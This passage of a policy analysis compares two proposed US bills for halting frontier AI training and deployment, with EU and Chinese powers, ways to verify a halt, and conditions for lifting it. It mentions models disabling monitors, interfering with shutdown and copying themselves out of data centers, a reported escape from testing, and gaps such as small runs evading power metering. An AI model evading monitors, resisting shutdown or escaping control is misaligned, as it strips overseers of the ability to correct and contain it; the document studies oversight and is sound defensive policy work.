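| How long it lasts | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 | No limit given |
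| Checks on compliance | None in the section | Audit, machine records or inspection |
| Highest civil penalty | $10 million per violation per day | $20 million per day |

A frontier developer could afford either fine for a while. The FRONTIER Act also provides for up to ten years in prison for anyone who willfully violates an order, which may worry executives more.

Under that bill, the Secretary of Commerce can act before anyone gets hurt, but must first find an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping someone make or release a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

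An order automatically covers any model made by modifying a named one, for instance by fine-tuning it, rounding its weights or merging it with another. It also covers models that the developer later trains largely on the named model's outputs. But it doesn't cover a model that the developer distilled before the order, or the base model from which the named one came, unless the Secretary names those too. Nor would it cover a rival's distilled copy, since the order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly joins in the forbidden work.

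An unfinished pretraining run is a harder case because the bill defines a frontier model as one *trained* with more than 10²⁶ operations. The hypothetical 70-day run passes that threshold on its 24th day. Before then, the developer could argue that there is no frontier model to suspend, even though the bill counts a company as a frontier developer as soon as it starts such a run. The legal basis for a halt would therefore be weakest early in the run, when a halt would prevent the most.

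Section 8 doesn't mention stored checkpoints either. The Secretary may restrict development, deployment and internal use, and can tie those restrictions to security measures, so the Secretary could probably order the files sealed. Ordering their deletion would go well beyond a suspension, and the AI Kill Switch Act effectively rules it out, because a company under an order must preserve the weights and the records of what the model did.

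The AI Kill Switch Act would also make companies prepare in advance. Homeland Security would have 90 days to write rules requiring them to be able to stop inference, cut off users and shut a model down. The rules would cover AI systems whose computing would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. At $2 per chip-hour, the hypothetical run reaches that cost on its 21st day. The bill would cover only companies that offer such technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, so it would exclude a secretive laboratory with no customers.

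Homeland Security can give an order only after a "covered incident". Ten deaths or $100 million in damage would qualify. So would a model interfering with its own shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, even if no one was harmed. After such an incident, this bill is therefore easier to use than the FRONTIER Act.

But the incident must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. So the bill might miss the event its supporters cite. A government lawyer could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. The definition of covered technology also doesn't require the company to sell that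 particular system. Both answers are plausible, but the sponsors would do better to settle this in the text than leave it to a court in an emergency.

The bill never mentions training. Its list of permitted actions is open-ended, so Homeland Security might claim the power to stop a run, but every action listed concerns a working system. An authority shouldn't count on the bill to halt pretraining. But an order to stop inference on the model would also stop its reinforcement learning, which depends on inference.

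Neither bill had become law by the end of November. Broadband Breakfast reported that the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted it passed before the Congress ended in January. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the FRONTIER Act was referred to two House committees the day it was introduced. Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that in August, Rep. Suhas Subramanyam pushed for a September committee session to amend the bill and add language on containing AI systems.

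Much of the remaining dispute is over what states may require of developers. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from imposing new requirements for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, all of which produce records useful for checking a halt. On November 19, Trahan's office published a revised summary describing a bill that would let states keep stronger rules, but no amended text had followed by the end of the month.

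### The same order under both bills

Suppose the hypothetical trillion-parameter model has finished pretraining, and its developer is now running a large round of reinforcement learning on it, split equally across four American campuses. The run has 60 days left. Engineers already use the base model to write code. An outside auditor concludes that the newest checkpoint could probably carry out a devastating cyberattack on its own. The checkpoint has not yet harmed anyone.

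The FRONTIER Act would allow an order at this point. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* of the original bill from Rep. Trahan's office (2026), licensed auditors would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then issue a provisional order. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip that step if the danger is too close.

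If the order covered only one campus for 45 days, the developer would lose about 11 days of work, or none if it found spare chips elsewhere. Section 8 allows an order against the whole run, which would make the developer lose the full 45 days. To make that order effective at all four campuses, the Secretary should send a copy to every company that owns or operates the machines, since anyone other than the developer is bound only if they know about it.

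The Secretary also has to choose which models to name. If the order names only the model in the reinforcement learning run, the engineers can keep using the base model, and the developer can start another run from it. Naming the base model prevents both, because the order then covers everything made from it. But the Secretary will eventually have to show that work on the base model is itself dangerous. A sensible compromise would be to forbid all further training of the base model but let engineers keep using it without tools or network access. Section 8 permits such partial restrictions.

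An order that forbids only "deployment" would still allow an outside laboratory to test the dangerous checkpoint, because the bill's definition leaves out access that a developer gives others mainly to develop or evaluate a model. The order has to list testing separately, as part of development or internal use.

After the developer receives the order, the dates could run as follows:

| Day | Event |
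|---|---|
| 0 | The provisional order takes effect |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
| 40 | Latest decision, if the developer waited until day 10 to apply |
| 45 | The provisional order ends unless a final order has replaced it |
| 135 | Latest end of a final order issued on day 45, unless the Secretary renews it |

An early request shortens this schedule, because the provisional order lapses seven days after the hearing decision. If the developer makes the request on the first day and the Secretary decides within a week, the Secretary has until about day 15 to issue a final order. A final order requires a written finding with its factual basis, so Commerce needs technical staff working before the provisional order goes out. The Secretary can't issue another provisional order on the same facts.

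Under the AI Kill Switch Act, nothing happens at first, because the auditor has found a danger, not an incident. If one of the engineers' coding agents then disabled a monitor during ordinary work, that would very likely qualify as an incident, but the company would have 15 days to report it. Homeland Security could then order the developer to stop inference on the base model, at least if the bill covers models that a company doesn't sell. Its power to stop the reinforcement learning run as well would depend on whether a court treated the model in training as part of the same technology. If the run were pretraining instead, all four campuses could probably continue.

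If Congress passed both bills, they would conflict. Section 8 would be the only legal way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law expressly refers to Section 8. The AI Kill Switch Act doesn't, though a single added sentence would fix that.

### Powers in Europe and China

Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

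These powers suit a model already on the European market. The Act largely exempts research and development before a model reaches that market, and Article 93 doesn't mention suspending a training run. The Commission might still demand safeguards during training, since under its guidelines a model's life begins with pretraining. But if the four campuses in the example were in Europe, the Commission would have a much clearer power to keep the finished model from customers than to stop the run.

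China's published planning is more general. The national emergency response plan, revised in early 2025, includes AI security among the risks officials must prepare for. A plan that broad establishes who takes charge in a crisis but gives no procedure for halting a training run. The Cybersecurity Law also allows the State Council, China's cabinet, to approve temporary limits on network communications in a particular area during a major emergency. Such limits could cut a campus off from the internet and other campuses, but training inside it could continue.

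Chinese officials may not need a special clause to make a company stop. But a foreign government will learn little from these documents about whether China would halt a run, or for how long.

### Checking that the halt holds

The AI Kill Switch Act requires the developer to confirm that it has carried out an order, and then requires Homeland Security to verify this. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act requires neither. A court can force a developer to comply once someone has shown a violation, but showing one is difficult without inspectors. The Secretary should therefore write the order so that inspectors' access is a condition of any work that may continue.

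An inspector on site can count the chips, see which are running, read the scheduler's list of jobs and compare the stored weights with the developer's inventory. These checks give good evidence about one campus on the day of the visit. For longer halts, Barnett and colleagues suggest a permanent government presence, possibly with cameras designed to resist tampering.

Job logs cover the time between visits. Larsen and Dean propose a system of verified compute disclosures for the whole company, which would work in three stages:

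1. The company records every workload, along with the chip-hours it used, the type of chip, the person who ran it and the model involved. It also notes whether the results fed into training.
2. It converts all the chips to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and estimates how much capacity was idle. People and AI classifiers then sort the workloads by whether they helped make models more capable.
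3. It publishes the totals, and an independent auditor verifies them.

Larsen and Dean designed this for companies that want to prove they are slowing down, and they are not very confident in any particular detail. It would also suit a compulsory halt, because logged and idle chip-hours must add up to the campus's capacity. The hypothetical campus has 100,000 chips and can supply 2.4 million chip-hours a day. If the log accounts for 2.23 million, the other 7 percent should be idle, and the inspector can ask to see the 7,000 supposedly idle chips. If those chips were in fact running, they could complete the small reinforcement learning stage from the earlier example, which needed 49 days on 10,000 H100s, in about 70 days.

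Sorting the work by purpose is much harder, and Larsen and Dean concede that there are many edge cases. An authority can avoid some of these disputes by forbidding specific models and kinds of job instead of "capabilities research" in general. Checking the log is then simpler, because the authority only has to find out whether anything trained or ran the named model.

Electricity use provides a check that doesn't depend on the developer's own records. Parshall's 2026 paper proposes looking for undeclared computing from the grid side, where a utility can measure a site's power without entering it. How small a violation such a meter can reveal depends largely on what the order allows to continue. Suppose 7,000 chips at the hypothetical campus are running when they should be idle, and idle servers draw 30 percent of full power, which is an assumption:

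| State of the rest of the campus | Expected power draw | Extra draw from the 7,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off | Close to zero | 11 MW |
| On but idle | 48 MW | 8 MW |
| Busy with permitted work | About 150 MW | 8 MW |

Nobody could miss the first case. In the last, the extra draw is about 5 percent of the total, and normal shifts in weather and customer demand could easily change the total by as much. A run on 64 chips draws only about 100 kilowatts and would not stand out in any of the three cases. An authority that cares more about certainty than about the other work at a campus should have the machines switched off.

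The pattern of power use can also help show whether training is continuing. In synchronous training, thousands of chips start and pause together for weeks, while customer use tends to rise and fall over the day. Synchronized swings in power are a good reason to send an inspector, but they aren't enough to identify the model or prove that anyone is training it.

Each of these records is weak evidence on its own. They become convincing when the chip count, the job log, the storage traffic and the electricity readings all agree, particularly since different people keep them. Together they can establish that a declared campus has stopped a large run, but not that nobody is continuing it at a campus the authority doesn't know about.

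### Which tools are ready

Barnett and colleagues rated 35 measures for halting or restricting AI in 2025. They gave 15 of them a high rating, meaning that no technological obstacle stands in the way. Another 12 were medium, which means they need significant work before real use, and eight were low, without even a working prototype. The most relevant for a halt are these:

| Rating | Measures |
|---|---|
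| High | Inspecting and continuously monitoring data centers; tracking chip shipments; setting compute thresholds; controls at the data center, such as kill switches for chips; outside testing of models; protection for whistleblowers |
| Medium | Gathering AI chips in declared data centers; deciding which data centers to monitor; defining dangerous levels of ability; placing auditors inside companies; securing weights; chips that can only run inference |
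| Low | Chips that report their location or enforce limits on their own use; monitoring workloads through software; automated auditors; monitoring consumer computers |

A measure can have a high rating even if nobody has set it up. An authority with no inspectors and no list of campuses can't begin monitoring on the day of an emergency, even if the technology is simple. Barnett and colleagues argue that international tracking of AI chips should begin soon, because it becomes harder the longer governments wait.

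The low rating for software monitoring matters for verified compute disclosures, which depend on the company's software to record every job. Barnett and colleagues warn that such monitoring may be easier to subvert than other methods, so it makes sense to pair the disclosures with inspections, which they rate as ready now. The rating for automated auditors may already be out of date, since OpenAI now has AI investigators read its agents' transcripts, though a company's own monitor is a poor substitute for an auditor that works for the authority.

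All these tools depend on the model still being in data centers. In an appendix on emergency shutdown, Barnett and colleagues consider a model that has copied itself elsewhere. Investigators would have to find its hardware, perhaps by tracing its internet addresses or recognising text it had written. They might fail completely. Meanwhile, cloud companies, online banks and job platforms could check their customers' identities more strictly, to keep the model from renting computers or earning money. Stock markets, power grids and supply chains could have automatic cutoffs, to keep one failure from spreading.

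The last resorts listed in the appendix are shutting down parts of the electrical grid, weapons that disable electronics over a wide area, and cyberweapons. Barnett and colleagues present these as topics for research and don't know whether they would work. Several would do enormous harm even if they worked, which is a strong reason to stop a dangerous model while it is still on a known campus.

### Lifting the halt

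The developer and the authority both need to know in advance what will end the halt. The FRONTIER Act requires every order to state the criteria for lifting it. The Secretary must lift all or part of the order once the developer meets those criteria or the risk has otherwise passed. The Secretary must also answer a developer's application within 14 days. The AI Kill Switch Act has no such criteria, so a company can challenge an order but can't end it by meeting stated conditions.

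Good conditions describe results that an inspector can observe. For the four-campus run, the order could require that outside testers repeat the tests that caused the alarm and that the model, with its new safeguards, no longer succeed at them. The developer's logs should also match the inspectors' chip counts and power readings for the whole halt, because unexplained chip-hours may mean that the run continued somewhere.

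Before restarting the run, the developer should prove that it can stop the run again. OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed when a model escaped in September, so an inspector should trigger a test shutdown without warning and measure the time until the last chip stops. The run could then resume at one campus, with a named person responsible for stopping it, and expand to the others after an agreed period without serious alerts.

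Some dangers have no known remedy. For example, nobody can prove that a highly capable model will never act against its developer's wishes, so an order that requires such proof before training resumes amounts to a permanent ban. If the authority wants a permanent ban, it should say so and defend it. The 90-day limit on final orders helps because the Secretary must make a new finding, based on current facts, for every renewal.

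A fixed end date shouldn't be the only condition for ending the halt. It protects the developer if the authority loses interest and never lifts the order, but the model doesn't become safer just because the date has passed.

### Objections to the power

An official could halt the wrong frontier run because early evidence may be thin. If the mistake left 100,000 chips idle for 45 days, it would waste 108 million chip-hours, or about $216 million at $2 per chip-hour. The actual loss would usually be smaller because the developer could use the chips for other work, but neither bill's emergency provisions offer compensation.

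The FRONTIER Act addresses this objection by requiring a hearing, where the Secretary must hand over the evidence and show that it is adequate. This protects a developer less than it seems to, because the Secretary may pick the hearing officer, and no court can review a provisional order until a final one replaces it, unless the developer claims a constitutional violation. An innocent company could lose 45 days without independent review. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company can get to court sooner. It has 48 hours to ask Homeland Security to reconsider, gets an answer within five days, and can petition a federal appeals court without waiting for a second order. The order stays in force meanwhile, so the FRONTIER Act could adopt this arrangement without slowing an emergency halt.

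Political abuse is a more serious worry than honest error. A government could halt a company's training run to punish the company for criticism or to help a competitor. Under Section 8, Congress receives a copy of every order within three days, and the Secretary must publish final orders with sensitive parts removed. But the Secretary doesn't have to publish provisional orders, and can overrule the under secretary responsible for AI security. Requiring the under secretary's agreement, or at least sending any written dissent to Congress, would make a purely political order harder to issue.

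The rule that Section 8 is the only route also limits abuse. In June the government used export controls to force the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. If the rule had been law, officials who acted because of an imminent catastrophic risk would have had to explain the risk in writing and accept a time limit. They could still have avoided Section 8 by giving a different reason, such as espionage.

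Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their measures would greatly expand government authority over AI, but argue that if governments waited until dangerous models were in wide use, they would need far more invasive measures, and even those might fail. This is a persuasive argument for preparing inspections and shutdown procedures early, but it doesn't show that one official should have the power to use them without a prompt check by someone else.

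Shutting down a model would also hurt its customers. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises the question of how businesses would keep operating if the government shut down a model they relied on. The AI Kill Switch Act at least directs Homeland Security to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and milder steps, such as slowing a model, disabling one ability or moving users to an earlier version. A hospital or power company will benefit from these steps only if it has tested its backup beforehand, and moving to an earlier version will help only if that version doesn't share the fault that led to the order.

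Finally, a halt can help rivals. Commerce could reduce that advantage by ordering several developers to halt at the same time, but Section 8 requires a finding of imminent catastrophic risk for each. Commerce would have the evidence for these findings only if it had already tested the rivals' models. To halt foreign developers with no American business, it would need their governments' cooperation.
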